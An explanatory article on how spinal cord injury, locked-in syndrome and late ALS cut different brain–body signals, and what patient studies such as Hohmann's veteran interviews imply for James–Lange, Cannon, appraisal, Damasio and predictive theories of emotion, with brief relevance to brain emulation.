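# Emotion and motivation without normal bodily feedback: spinal cord injury, locked-in syndrome and brain emulation

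## Which signals between brain and body are lost in spinal cord injury and locked-in syndrome?

Spinal cord injury damages the nerve tissue that runs from the brainstem down through the spine, and the person loses some or all movement and sensation below the damage. Locked-in syndrome (LIS) is much rarer. People with it are awake and can think, but they cannot speak or move anything except, usually, their eyes. Both conditions break connections between brain and body while leaving most of the brain undamaged, so patients have served as test cases for theories that people feel emotion largely through the body. On such theories, fear would lose much of its force without the pounding heart and tight stomach. William James argued for this view in 1884, and Walter Cannon later disputed it. The same evidence bears on brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain that is detailed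 enough to reproduce its behaviour and psychology, because an emulation might have no body or only a simulated one.

Spinal cord injury and locked-in syndrome block quite different signals between brain and body, and both leave some signals intact. A patient's report of undiminished fear can count against a bodily theory of emotion only if the injury stopped the signals the theory relies on.

### Routes in and routes out

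Afferent signals travel from the body to the brain, and efferent signals travel from the brain to the body. Some efferent signals are voluntary commands to muscles. Others go through the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that automatically control the heart, blood vessels, glands and gut. Its sympathetic branch mostly arouses the body, and its parasympathetic branch mostly calms it.

Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, gut activity, temperature and pain, whether or not the person is aware of it. Wang and Chang (2023), in *The Coding Logic of Interoception*, describe two main routes, sensory nerves and the bloodstream. "Bodily feedback" covers all information about the body's state that reaches the brain by either route, including signals that an emotional reaction causes.

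Many sensory nerves enter the spinal cord segment by segment. Anatomists number the segments by region: C1 to C8 in the neck, T1 to T12 in the chest, L1 to L5 in the lower back and S1 to S5 at the base. These nerves carry touch, limb position, temperature and pain from skin and muscle, as well as many signals from the organs. The nerves from the heart enter mainly between C7 and T4. The signals then travel up the cord to the brain in long tracts, so a complete cut blocks all those that enter below it.

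The vagus nerve links the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, report that about 80% of its fibres are afferent, meaning they carry signals to the brain, although the nerve is best known for its calming output. Another cranial nerve, the glossopharyngeal, carries signals about blood pressure and blood oxygen from sensors in the neck. Both nerves end in a region of the lower brainstem called the nucleus tractus solitarius. According to Wang and Chang, the vagus densely supplies the oesophagus, stomach and intestine but is largely absent from the last part of the colon and the rectum. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb with many exceptions, that the vagus carries signals within the normal range and the spinal nerves carry extreme ones.

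Spinal cord damage does not block signals that reach the brain through the bloodstream. A barrier keeps most circulating molecules out of the brain, but a few small regions lack it. One of them, the area postrema, responds to toxins and can set off vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, monitors salt and helps to drive thirst. Ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases in hunger, reaches the hypothalamus and promotes eating.

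A small imaging experiment suggests that the vagus nerve can carry sensation around a spinal cord injury even from the pelvis, where standard anatomical maps show little of the nerve. In *Brain activation during vaginocervical self-stimulation and orgasm in women* (2004), four women with complete injuries and one with an incomplete injury, all at T10 or higher, stimulated the cervix inside a brain scanner. In all five, the lower part of the nucleus tractus solitarius, where the vagus ends, became active and the fingers became less sensitive to pain. Three had orgasms, with activity in the insula, amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex, which are also active in studies of emotion. The study was very small and did not record from the vagus itself. Still, the injuries were above the point where the known genital nerves enter the cord, which leaves few other routes for the signal.

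Interoception can still be impaired when the vagus nerve is intact. In *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries*, De Martino, De Bartolo and colleagues (2021) note that spinal lesions leave the vagal pathway untouched, but they describe people with injuries above T6 who have trouble feeling hunger or thirst and are less aware of their heartbeat.

### Lesion level and completeness

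The sympathetic nerve cells through which the brain acts on the organs lie in the spinal cord between T1 and L2, and those for the heart lie between T1 and T4 (Wulf and Tom, 2023, *Consequences of spinal cord injury on the sympathetic nervous system*). Every sympathetic command from the brain must therefore travel down through the neck before leaving the cord. Parasympathetic nerves leave from the brainstem, mainly through the vagus, and from sacral segments S2 to S4.

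Because of this layout, the height of an injury matters a great deal. A complete lesion above T1 removes all of the brain's control over the sympathetic system. With a lesion at T11, most of the sympathetic outflow, including all of the outflow to the heart, leaves the cord above the damage and remains under the brain's control. A lesion at L3 is below the lowest sympathetic segment, so it removes none of that control, though the person may still need a wheelchair.

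High spinal cord injuries can limit how far heart rate rises during exercise. Leicht, Paulson and colleagues (2017), in *Salivary alpha amylase not chromogranin A reflects sympathetic activity*, had 26 elite wheelchair athletes push on a treadmill to exhaustion. Heart rate peaked at 183 beats a minute in the athletes without spinal injury, 181 in those with injuries between T6 and L1, and 127 in those with complete injuries at C6 or C7.

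The other half of the diagnosis is completeness, meaning whether any sensation or movement remains below the lesion. Clinicians grade it on the Impairment Scale of the American Spinal Injury Association (ASIA), part of a standard examination that, according to *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury*, dates from 1982 and last changed in 2019. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, give the grades in their 1997 wording, which comes to this:

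- A (complete): no sensation or movement in S4–S5, the lowest segments, which serve the area around the anus.
- B: sensation but no movement below the lesion, with sensation reaching S4–S5.
- C: some movement below the lesion, but more than half of the key muscles there are too weak to work against gravity.
- D: some movement below the lesion, and at least half of the key muscles can work against gravity.
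- E: normal sensation and movement.

These grades don't measure autonomic nerve function, which matters most to bodily theories of emotion. Sahota, Lucci and colleagues (2022), in *Cardiovascular and cerebrovascular responses to urodynamics testing after spinal cord injury*, assessed it in 22 people using noradrenaline in the blood and slow waves in blood pressure. Sixteen had injuries at T6 or above, where doctors expect serious autonomic problems. Only nine met the criteria for a complete autonomic injury. *Autonomic function and exercise performance in elite athletes* describes athletes with motor-complete neck injuries whose hearts still speed up markedly in exercise. Johnston and Grau (2026), in *Autonomic dysfunction and hemodynamic management after acute spinal cord injury*, conclude that neither level nor grade reliably predicts cardiovascular instability. A group of "complete cervical"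 patients in an emotion study may well include some who still have a sympathetic response to fear, and researchers can't identify them without measuring that response.

### A fright after a complete injury at C6

A hypothetical man has a complete spinal cord injury at C6, which is his lowest normal segment. In this example, the injury is also complete for the autonomic nerves. He can bend his elbows and feel his thumbs, but he has no feeling or movement in his trunk and legs. When a car swerves towards his wheelchair, he sees the danger as fast as anyone would and his brain sends out the usual commands, but whether each command arrives depends on its route.

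The vagus nerve still supplies his heart. It keeps the heart rate down at rest, so the heart speeds up somewhat when vagal activity falls and slows when it rises. Painful shocks to the arm slowed the hearts of the spinal patients whom Nicotra and colleagues tested. He lacks the sympathetic drive from T1 to T4 that would push the rate much higher and make each beat more forceful.

The inner part of each adrenal gland releases adrenaline on a sympathetic nerve signal, which does not arrive after a high spinal cord injury. The outer part releases cortisol in response to a pituitary hormone that travels in the blood, so cortisol still rises, though over minutes. In the treadmill study, adrenaline stayed at 0.02 nanograms per millilitre in athletes with C6 or C7 injuries, but rose from 0.05 to 0.14 in those without spinal injury. Cortisol rose by roughly the same amount in every group. These figures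 come from exhausting exercise, so they cannot show how large the response to fear would be, but fear acts on the adrenal glands through the same nerve and hormone pathways.

Spinal cord injury can block the signals from the brain that make the palms and soles sweat. *Applications of pelvic neurophysiology testing in clinical practice* reports that a mild shock produces a recordable sweat response in the palms when the lesion lies below T3, and in both the palms and soles only when it lies below T12. The sweat glands still work. Stimulating a pelvic nerve can produce a response in the soles even after a complete neck injury, through a reflex in the spinal cord that doesn't involve the brain.

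A frightened man with a complete spinal cord injury in the lower neck still gasps, because the nerve to the diaphragm leaves the cord between C3 and C5, above the injury. The muscles between his ribs don't contract, so his breath is shallower and his shout weaker. His face shows fear normally because the seventh cranial nerve controls the muscles of expression, as *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* notes. But it does not go pale or sweat, because the sympathetic fibres to the head leave the cord at the top of the chest, below the injury.

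His brain receives signals about his startled face, his tight neck and shoulders, the stretch of his lungs, his heartbeat, his blood pressure and his stomach, and some cortisol reaches it later. It gets no surge of adrenaline, no feedback from clammy hands or braced legs, and none of the signals from the heart and gut that normally travel through the spinal cord. Much of this feedback is missing because his body never produced the response. His vagus nerve could carry signals of a racing heartbeat to the brain, but his heart has only sped up a little.

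In the treadmill study, the athletes with neck injuries rated their effort at 20, the top of the scale and no lower than the others, although their adrenaline stayed flat and their heart rate was 127 beats per minute. The test ran until they could not go on, so high ratings were close to certain, and effort is not an emotion. Still, this means that a strong bodily feeling can survive the loss of several of its usual signals.

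The spinal cord below the injury remains active. Without restraint from the brain, a full bladder or bowel can trigger a surge of sympathetic activity called autonomic dysreflexia. When Sahota and colleagues filled people's bladders with water, systolic blood pressure peaked at an average of 207 mmHg in those with autonomically complete injuries. *Intraspinal Plasticity Associated With the Development of Autonomic Dysreflexia* lists headache, flushing, sweating and anxiety among the symptoms. So the same man might not sweat after nearly crashing his car, but flush and sweat that evening because of a blocked catheter. Patients could easily report such episodes on questionnaires that ask how often they feel worked up.

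### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome (LIS) usually begins with a stroke in the front, or base, of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. The fibres that control voluntary movement of the limbs, face, tongue and throat run through this area, so a small area of damage can stop nearly all movement and speech. The cells that control vertical eye movement lie higher up, in the midbrain, so this damage leaves them intact. *Locked-In Syndrome* (Halan, Ortiz and colleagues, 2021) cites a series of 139 patients, 82 of whom had a stroke at the base of the pons. Causes in the rest included trauma, tumours and brain inflammation.

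Neurologists distinguish three types of locked-in syndrome (LIS) by what movement remains (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, *A survey on self-assessed well-being*). In classic LIS, the person can blink or move the eyes vertically, and communicates by code. In incomplete LIS, some other voluntary movement remains, such as in a finger or the head. In total LIS, or the completely locked-in state, the person cannot move even the eyes. A person's type can change over time. Of the 65 long-term patients in that survey, 70% had recovered some limb movement and 55% some speech, so a "locked-in" sample often includes many people with the incomplete form.

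Sensation mostly survives in locked-in syndrome (LIS) because the sensory pathways run to the side of the usual damage, although Halan and colleagues report a range from normal to absent. The vagus nerve joins the brainstem below the pons, and the spinal cord is intact. The anatomy therefore suggests that a person with classic LIS who sees something terrifying should still have a racing heart, sweaty palms and a surge of adrenaline, and should feel them, but be unable to scream, flinch or look frightened. The damage varies between strokes, and breathing often becomes irregular when it extends further back, but LIS typically removes mainly voluntary output. If people with LIS report vivid emotions, that is evidence against the idea that emotion needs action or facial expression. It is only weak evidence against James's theory, because most of the bodily feedback remains.

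Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can lead to a similar state. Over years, it kills the nerve cells that control muscles, until the diaphragm fails and the person needs a ventilator. Eye movement usually lasts longest, but it can also be lost. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* cites a German group of patients who had long-term ventilation withdrawn, 41% of whom had partial or complete eye paralysis. The review also links failing eye control to wider degeneration in the brain and possibly to cognitive impairment, so late ALS is a less clean test than a stroke confined to the pons.

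It can be unclear whether a completely locked-in person with ALS is still conscious. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, one man with electrodes in his motor cortex learned to pick letters by raising and lowering the firing of his neurons, and spelled out his needs and experiences. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes two other men who could no longer communicate at all, and argues that their end-stage disease had impaired their consciousness.

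| Condition | Signals in | Voluntary signals out | Autonomic signals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete injury at C6 | Cranial nerves (including the vagus) and blood; skin and muscle only from the head, neck, shoulders and the outer side of the arms down to the thumbs | Face, neck, diaphragm, part of the arms | Cranial parasympathetic only; no sympathetic control |
| Complete injury at L3 | Nearly all except parts of the legs and pelvis | All except parts of the legs, bladder and bowel | All sympathetic; no sacral parasympathetic control |
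| Classic LIS after a stroke in the pons | Mostly intact, but variable | Vertical eye movement and blinking | Mostly intact |
| Late ALS | Mostly intact | Eye movement, until that fails | Probably mostly intact |

### What "emotion" can mean in a study

Studies of these patients have measured different things, and we can infer little about one from a finding about another. A bodily reaction is a change in the heart, glands, breathing or muscles, which instruments can record whether or not the person notices it. Emotional intensity is how strongly someone feels an emotion when it occurs, not how often it occurs or whether it is pleasant. The man at C6 has, by definition, a reduced bodily reaction to the car. Whether his fear is any weaker is an open question that only he can answer, and he has to rely on memory if he is comparing it with his fear before the injury.

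Mood lasts longer, over days or weeks, and needs no particular object. It is also the factor most likely to confound the comparison, because a spinal injury brings grief, pain and lost work along with the cut nerves, and depression can change how strongly people feel other emotions. Nicotra and colleagues thought mood confounds many of the older studies, and they checked their seven patients for anxiety and depression before scanning them.

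Subjective wellbeing is a person's own rating of how well their life is going. Someone can rate their life highly during a low week, or have intense feelings in a life they rate poorly. Motivation and values concern what a person wants, will work for, or refuses, and they need not follow arousal. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues, 2022) treats bodily arousal and the urge to approach or avoid as separate influences on how people cope with distracting emotional material. It notes that nobody had yet directly tested how spinal injury affects either influence.

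People's wants can also differ from what their wellbeing would suggest. Among the people with locked-in syndrome whom Bruno and colleagues classed as happy, only about half said they would want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

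## Why would losing bodily feedback be expected to change emotion?

In *What is an Emotion?*, James argued that seeing a bear directly sets off trembling, a pounding heart and other bodily changes, and that the feeling of these changes is the fear. Most people assume instead that the fear comes first and causes the trembling and running. On his view, a person who could not feel the bodily changes could still see the bear and judge it wise to run, but would not be afraid. His was the original peripheral feedback theory, a term for any theory that perceived bodily changes make up an emotional feeling or give it its full strength.

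### James and Lange on the numb body

James's main argument was a thought experiment in which we imagine strong fear and then take away the quickened heartbeat, shallow breath, trembling lips, weak limbs, gooseflesh and stirring in the gut. James found that only a cold judgement that the situation was dangerous remained. He admitted that some people who tried the exercise disagreed. It is weak evidence in any case, because someone who can't picture fear without a racing heart may never have had one without the other.

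Still, the exercise leads to a prediction about patients. James thought that if his own body became wholly numb, he would lose all his emotions and live a merely intellectual life. He limited this to emotions with an obvious bodily side, such as fear, rage and grief. He classed the quiet satisfaction of solving a problem as closer to a judgement, unless a bodily thrill came with it. A paralysed person who still enjoys chess would therefore not be evidence against his theory.

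James also described the kind of patient who could settle the matter, someone with no sensation inside or outside the body but with normal movement and intelligence. He wrote that if strong emotion persisted in such a person, it would overthrow the theory. He knew of one similar case, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice treated by the German physician Adolf Strümpell. The boy had no feeling anywhere in his body, and his only working senses were sight in one eye and hearing in one ear. He seemed ashamed when he soiled his bed, and he grieved that he could no longer taste a favourite dish. When James wrote to ask for more details, Strümpell replied that the boy had also quarrelled with the attendants and feared punishment, and that the case did not seem to support the theory.

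James answered that behaviour does not prove feeling. A stranger who watched the boy eat would assume that he was hungry, and might be wrong. Nobody had asked the boy what he felt. James conceded that his theory would be wrong if the boy had recognised his old shame and anger. But he could not believe that the feelings would be identical, because losing the body's contribution to an emotion would have to "diminish its volume in some way". This claim is far weaker than his original one. If a patient's anger faded by a third, that would be consistent with the weaker claim but would be evidence against the original.

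The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885, but he based it on the circulation alone. He traced all emotion to the vasomotor centre, the part of the brainstem that widens and narrows the blood vessels, and held that without it people would feel no joy, anger, care or fear. That centre acts mainly through the sympathetic nerves, so if Lange was right, a complete spinal cord injury in the neck should almost abolish emotion, and an injury at L3 should leave it unchanged.

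James's 1884 version makes a less definite prediction about neck injuries, because it also includes feedback from the face, breathing and muscles, some of which these injuries spare. Reisenzein and Stephan's *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion* (2014) points out that James narrowed the theory ten years later, in reply to critics, by treating changes in the viscera (the internal organs) as the only bodily changes that mattered.

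### Cannon's objections

Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, set out five objections from physiology, and they have not aged equally well.

Cannon first cited experiments on animals whose organs had been surgically disconnected from the brain. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, so that no nerve linked the brain to the heart, lungs, stomach or bowels. One excitable dog still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear as plainly as before. Cannon and two colleagues removed the whole sympathetic nervous system from cats and kept them healthy for many months. Faced with a barking dog, the cats reacted as usual except that their fur did not stand up. They hissed, growled, flattened their ears, bared their teeth and raised a paw to strike.

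The psychologist James Angell and the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued that Sherrington's dogs proved nothing about felt emotion, which was the same reply James had given to Strümpell. Cannon accepted that nobody could say whether the animals felt anything, but he thought it significant that an operation that should have destroyed most of their emotion left their behaviour unchanged. His own paper gives a good reason to side with Angell and Perry. It describes people with brain damage who have uncontrollable fits of laughing or crying, in one case for four hours, and who may look convulsed with laughter without feeling amused. It also describes cats that displayed complete fury after surgeons had removed their cortex. If those people can express an emotion without feeling it, a dog's snarling is poor evidence that it feels angry. Human patients became so important to the dispute because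 they can say what they feel.

Cannon next argued that very different states produce the same changes in the organs. Fear and rage both bring a fast heart, narrowed vessels, raised blood sugar and a release of adrenaline. Fever and cold produce most of these changes too, and suffocation nearly all of them. If emotion were the feeling of such changes, fear should feel like rage, and a chill should feel like both. Angell and Perry suggested that muscle tension might distinguish these states. *Feelings and the body* (2009), a review of later research, found mixed results but an overall trend towards some emotion-specific activity in the autonomic nerves. Reisenzein and Stephan reply that such patterns are averages over groups, and that emotions and bodily patterns typically match much less closely within individuals. They add that disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilation seem to have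 different bodily patterns, though people presumably feel the same emotion in both cases. Cannon's objection suggests that a patient could lose the heat of anger and still have no trouble telling it from fear.

Cannon also argued that the organs are too insensitive to supply much feeling. Surgeons could cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort, and he wrote that the nerves to the organs might contain only a tenth as many sensory fibres as motor ones. This has held up the least well of his objections, because his figure came from a study of the hypogastric nerves, which serve the pelvis, whereas most fibres in the vagus nerve are sensory. But he was right that people are unaware of most signals from their organs. This counts against James's assumption that people feel every bodily change at least dimly, but not against later theories that let unconscious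 signals shape a feeling.

The slow response of the organs was another difficulty for James's theory. In the studies Cannon cited, the smooth muscle of the organs took from a quarter of a second to almost a second to start responding. Salivary glands took two to four seconds, sweat glands about three seconds and stomach glands six minutes. Yet people often reacted emotionally to pictures within 0.8 seconds. Feedback from the organs therefore arrives too late to start an emotion. It could still strengthen or prolong one, which is all that James's weaker claim requires.

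Finally, Cannon cited the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón, who induced bodily arousal in a large number of people by injecting them with adrenaline. They reported throbbing arteries, a tight throat, trembling and chills, and some said they felt "as if afraid" while remaining calm. A minority did become emotional, usually sad, in some cases only after Marañón had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents. These results count against the idea that bodily changes are enough to produce emotion. They leave open whether bodily changes are necessary for emotion, which patients with spinal injuries can help answer.

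In place of the bodily theory, Cannon proposed that emotion arises in and around the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. When something alarming happens, this region sends commands down to the body and, almost simultaneously, signals up to the cortex, which add the feeling. His favourite evidence came from people with damage to one side of the thalamus. On the affected side of the body, a pinprick distressed them more and warmth could delight them. Cannon argued that feedback from the heart and gut could not explain this difference, because those organs do not react on only one side. On his theory, a spinal injury blocks the commands to the body but not the signals to the cortex, so emotion should feel the same as before.

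A human case seemed to support him. In 1921 the New York neurologist Charles Dana described a woman of 40 who had broken her neck and lost all movement and sensation below it. She lived for nearly a year and showed grief, joy, displeasure and affection, and Dana detected no change in her personality. Her case is hard to reconcile with Lange's theory but is less of a problem for James's, because she could still move and feel her face, her vagus nerve was intact, and a doctor's impression that a patient is still affectionate is weak evidence that her affection feels as strong as it did.

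### Arousal, interpretation and appraisal

Some of Marañón's patients wept after talking about their dead parents, which suggests a compromise in which the body determines how strong an emotion is and the mind determines which emotion it is. The American psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed this in 1962. They injected students with either adrenaline or salt water and told them it was a vitamin. Only some of those who got adrenaline knew to expect a pounding heart and shaking hands. Each student then waited with an actor who behaved either playfully or angrily. Schachter and Singer expected students who could not explain their arousal to interpret it as the actor's emotion, and these students did follow the actor's mood more than those who knew what the drug would do. But they did not clearly differ from the students who got salt water, so the experiment is weak evidence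 that the adrenaline itself mattered.

The theory nonetheless predicts that people with a high spinal cord injury should feel the same kinds of emotion as before, but less strongly. They can interpret a threat or an insult as well as ever, but they have less bodily arousal. Schachter found support for this in George Hohmann's interviews with paralysed veterans, many of whom said that their fear and anger had faded.

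Appraisal theorists, such as Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus, give the body a smaller part. They hold that emotion arises when people evaluate what an event means for their goals: a loss brings sadness, and a threat they may be unable to handle brings fear. The bodily reaction is a consequence, so cutting the nerves should not change emotion directly, though it may well change the evaluations. For example, a man who can no longer jump out of the way has good reason to be more afraid of a swerving car.

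Reisenzein and Stephan defend such a position, and ask why only some bodily feelings should count as emotions. Hiccups, shivering and the effects of caffeine are vivid bodily feelings, and nobody has identified what fear has that they lack. They also argue that feelings and bodily changes don't move together nearly closely enough to be the same thing. For example, a child's fear may rise and fall as a wasp hovers nearer and farther. If James was right, a whole pattern of heart rate, blood pressure and sweating must rise and fall too, each time slightly before the fear. They think most of these reactions are too slow for that, though they know of no experiment that has tested it. In laboratory studies where people rate their feelings while instruments record their bodies, the match is usually modest.

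A defender of James could answer that the instruments record only a few bodily changes, while James's theory concerned the combined effect of a very large number. That answer protects the theory but makes it nearly untestable. It seems reasonable to conclude, as Reisenzein and Stephan say most psychologists do, that emotion doesn't need bodily feedback but that feedback can influence it under some conditions.

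They also offer an alternative explanation of that influence. People can find it difficult to judge how angry they are, and may use a pounding heart as a clue. If so, patient interviews are harder to interpret, because a man who says his anger has weakened since his injury may be just as angry as before and merely lack one of the clues he used to judge it.

### Simulated and predicted bodies

In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio revived the bodily theory in a form that allows emotion to continue when the body's signals are lost. *Minding the body* (Damasio and Damasio, 2006) describes two mechanisms. In the body loop, the brain changes the state of the body, and nerves and blood-borne chemicals carry signals of the change back to brain regions that map the body. In the as-if body loop, the regions that trigger an emotion, such as the amygdala, act directly on those maps, so the brain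 can represent a racing heart before the heart speeds up, or even if it never does. On this account, a person feels the bodily state that the maps represent, even if the body is not in that state.

This answers several old objections. Simulation is fast, so the slowness of the organs no longer matters, and it could produce fear in someone whose body cannot react. James had considered a similar idea in a footnote, that people might sense the outgoing commands to the body before any change took place, but he rejected it because he thought the evidence was against it.

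The case for the as-if loop is only suggestive. Damasio and Damasio describe their early evidence as circumstantial: the necessary connections exist, simulation would save time and energy, and the brain already does something comparable when it signals the visual system before an eye movement. They find further support in mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey moves its hand and when it watches someone else do so. But this is an analogy, and the ability to represent another's hand movement does not show that a brain can produce the feeling of a heartbeat without signals from the heart.

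Reisenzein and Stephan argue that Cannon's theory is James's theory moved inside the brain, and that the as-if loop is another version of James's theory moved there. One objection to James's theory therefore also applies to the as-if loop. If the body's reactions are too uniform to distinguish fear from rage, a faithful simulation of them will also be too uniform.

More recent theories, including those of the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, give prediction the central role. They propose that the brain continually predicts the body's signals from past experience and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. It can reduce any mismatch, called a prediction error, by revising the prediction or by changing the body to fit it, for example by speeding up the heart. For Seth, an emotional feeling is the brain's best guess about what is causing its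 internal signals. Barrett adds that the brain interprets this guess using concepts learned from earlier episodes, so the same churning stomach can be felt as dread in a hospital waiting room and hunger in a restaurant.

In other versions, emotion comes mainly from the errors themselves. Poerio, Kondo and Moore (2024), in *Sensing and feeling*, summarise a model in which poorly predicted signals about the body's position increase interoceptive prediction errors, which then generate emotional experience. If a feeling consists of the prediction, it can continue when a spinal injury stops the signals, much as an amputee may go on feeling a missing hand. If it depends on errors, the effect of the injury depends on how the brain treats the absence of signals.

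### Could any patient prove these theories wrong?

The as-if loop seems compatible with anything the man with the C6 injury could say about his near miss with the car. If he was as frightened as he would have been before the injury, that could be explained by simulation making up for the missing signals. If he was less frightened, it could be explained by the simulation being imperfect and the real body loop mattering. Damasio and Damasio hold that the brain simulates body states "in certain circumstances", and unless someone specifies those circumstances in advance, either report will fit the theory.

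Prediction theories are just as flexible. Their proponents usually add that the brain weights each signal by how reliable it expects the signal to be. If his brain gives great weight to the absence of signals from below the injury, it will infer that his body is calm, and his fear should be weaker. If it gives that absence no weight, the old prediction of a pounding heart goes uncorrected, and his fear should feel normal. If it keeps expecting a surge that never comes, the feeling might even be stronger or stranger. Unless researchers can measure the weights independently, they can use the theory to explain any of these outcomes afterwards but not to predict which will occur.

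Patients with brain damage provide a stricter test. If feelings depend on the brain's maps of the body, destroying those maps should destroy the feelings, even if the spinal cord is intact. The insula, a fold of cortex that receives many signals from the organs, was a leading candidate for such a map. Yet after encephalitis destroyed the insula on both sides of one patient's brain, the patient still felt pain, pleasure, happiness and sadness. Damasio concluded that maps in the upper brainstem can support feeling without the insula. That may be right, since the brainstem does contain such maps. The decisive case would be a patient who had lost them too, but damage to that part of the brainstem tends to cause coma, which would prevent the patient from reporting whether feeling had gone.

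A weaker but feasible test would use time since injury. Damasio and Damasio suggest that the brain simulates a state more easily when it has mapped that state before. The simulation might then deteriorate over decades without new signals, and it should be poorest in people injured at birth. If such people had emotions as intense and varied as everyone else's, the as-if loop would be much less convincing, though a defender could still point to the signals that travel through the vagus nerve and the blood.

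### Necessary, amplifying or formative

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three different claims about what bodily feedback does.

The necessity claim is that nobody can feel an emotion without bodily feedback. One person with strong feelings and no feedback at all would refute it, but spinal cord injury never removes all feedback. Even a man injured at C6 still receives signals from his face, vagus nerve and blood. Patients like him can refute only narrower versions of the claim, such as Lange's, that specify which signals are required.

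If bodily feedback makes emotions stronger, as the amplifier claim holds, people with spinal injuries should have the same emotions as before but feel them less intensely, and the loss should be greater the higher the injury. A single exception proves little, so researchers need to compare groups and rule out depression, pain and changed circumstances. Evidence from everyday life is ambiguous. Poerio and colleagues describe a study that prompted people ten times a day over five or seven days to report what they were attending to and how they felt. Those who attended more to their heartbeat, breathing or hunger also reported more unpleasant feelings and more fatigue, while attention to sounds showed no such link. But feeling unwell also draws attention to the body, so the attention may be a result of the feelings rather than their cause.

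The developmental claim is that the brain needs bodily feedback to learn its emotions but can later manage without it. Barrett's theory, in which people construct emotions from learned concepts, fits this claim well, as does the as-if loop. Adults paralysed in a car crash tell us almost nothing about it, because their brains had already had decades of normal feedback. If such a person's fear were undiminished, that would count against the necessity claim, at least for the lost signals, but not against the developmental one. The distinction also matters for brain emulation, because a copy of an adult brain would keep whatever that brain had already learned from its body.

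The table gives predictions for someone injured as an adult. They assume the neck injury is also complete for the autonomic nerves, and they leave out the effects of grief, pain and lost independence.

| Theory | Complete injury in the neck | Low injury, such as L3 | Classic LIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| James, 1884 | Fear, anger and grief much weaker, with some feeling left from the face, breathing and vagus | Slightly weaker | Weaker, because feedback from expression and movement is gone, but far from absent |
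| Lange | Almost no emotion | No change | Little or no change |
| Cannon | No change | No change | No change |
| Schachter and Singer | Same kinds of emotion, but weaker | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Appraisal theories | No direct change, though new dangers and losses may alter which emotions occur | Same as for a neck injury | Same as for a neck injury |
| Damasio | Weaker or unchanged, depending on how well simulation replaces the lost signals | Little or no change | Unchanged, or somewhat weaker if feedback from movement matters |
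| Prediction theories (Seth, Barrett) | Weaker, unchanged or altered, depending on how the brain weights the missing signals | Little or no change | Little change, unless failed predictions about movement matter |

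## Do people feel emotions less strongly after spinal cord injury?

The theories disagree most about people with neck injuries, so researchers have asked such people whether they feel as much as they used to, and have heard conflicting answers. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, reported that fear, anger and sexual excitement had weakened in most of the paralysed men he interviewed, especially those with high injuries. Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, put similar questions to Dutch patients and found that their emotions had, if anything, grown stronger. Both studies found that many patients cried more easily than before.

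### Hohmann's interviews with 25 veterans

Hohmann was a psychologist at the Veterans Administration hospital in Long Beach, California, and was himself paraplegic. He interviewed 25 male outpatients, all of whom he knew (his abstract gives the number as 26, but his text and tables give 25). They were 27 to 47 years old and had been injured 2 to 17 years earlier. He looked for five men at each of five levels of injury: neck, upper chest, lower chest, lower back and sacral. All the injuries seemed complete on examination, but the three men with the highest injuries must have kept some connections, because a complete cut at that height would have stopped their breathing.

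He chose men who had finished high school, had no serious psychiatric problems and had had sexual relationships before the injury, so that they could make the comparisons he wanted. For each emotion, he asked them to recall a notable experience from before the injury and a comparable one since. He coded "about the same" as no change, a plain statement such as "I feel it less, I guess" as a decrease, and an emphatic or colourful statement as a great decrease. The difference between a decrease and a great decrease may therefore partly reflect how expressively each man spoke.

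| Feeling | Greatly decreased | Decreased | No change | Increased | Greatly increased | Unable to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 10 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 8 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 6 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grief | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall estimate | 6 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Decreases outnumbered increases by far more than chance would produce for sexual excitement, fear, anger and the overall estimate, and increases did so for sentimentality. But the theories also make predictions about the height of the injury. This is how many of the five men at each level reported a decrease, with the number of great decreases in brackets:

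| Injury | Sexual excitement | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 5 (4) | 5 (4) | 5 (2) |
| Upper chest | 5 (4) | 5 (3) | 5 (1) |
| Lower chest | 5 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (2) |
| Lower back | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 3 (1) |
| Sacral | 4 (0) | 0 (0) | 3 (0) |

Hohmann noted that men with higher injuries tended to report larger decreases in emotion, but did not test this trend statistically. The trend is strong for fear and much weaker for anger. Seven of the ten men with neck or upper chest injuries reported a great decrease in fear, compared with none of the ten with lower back or sacral injuries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

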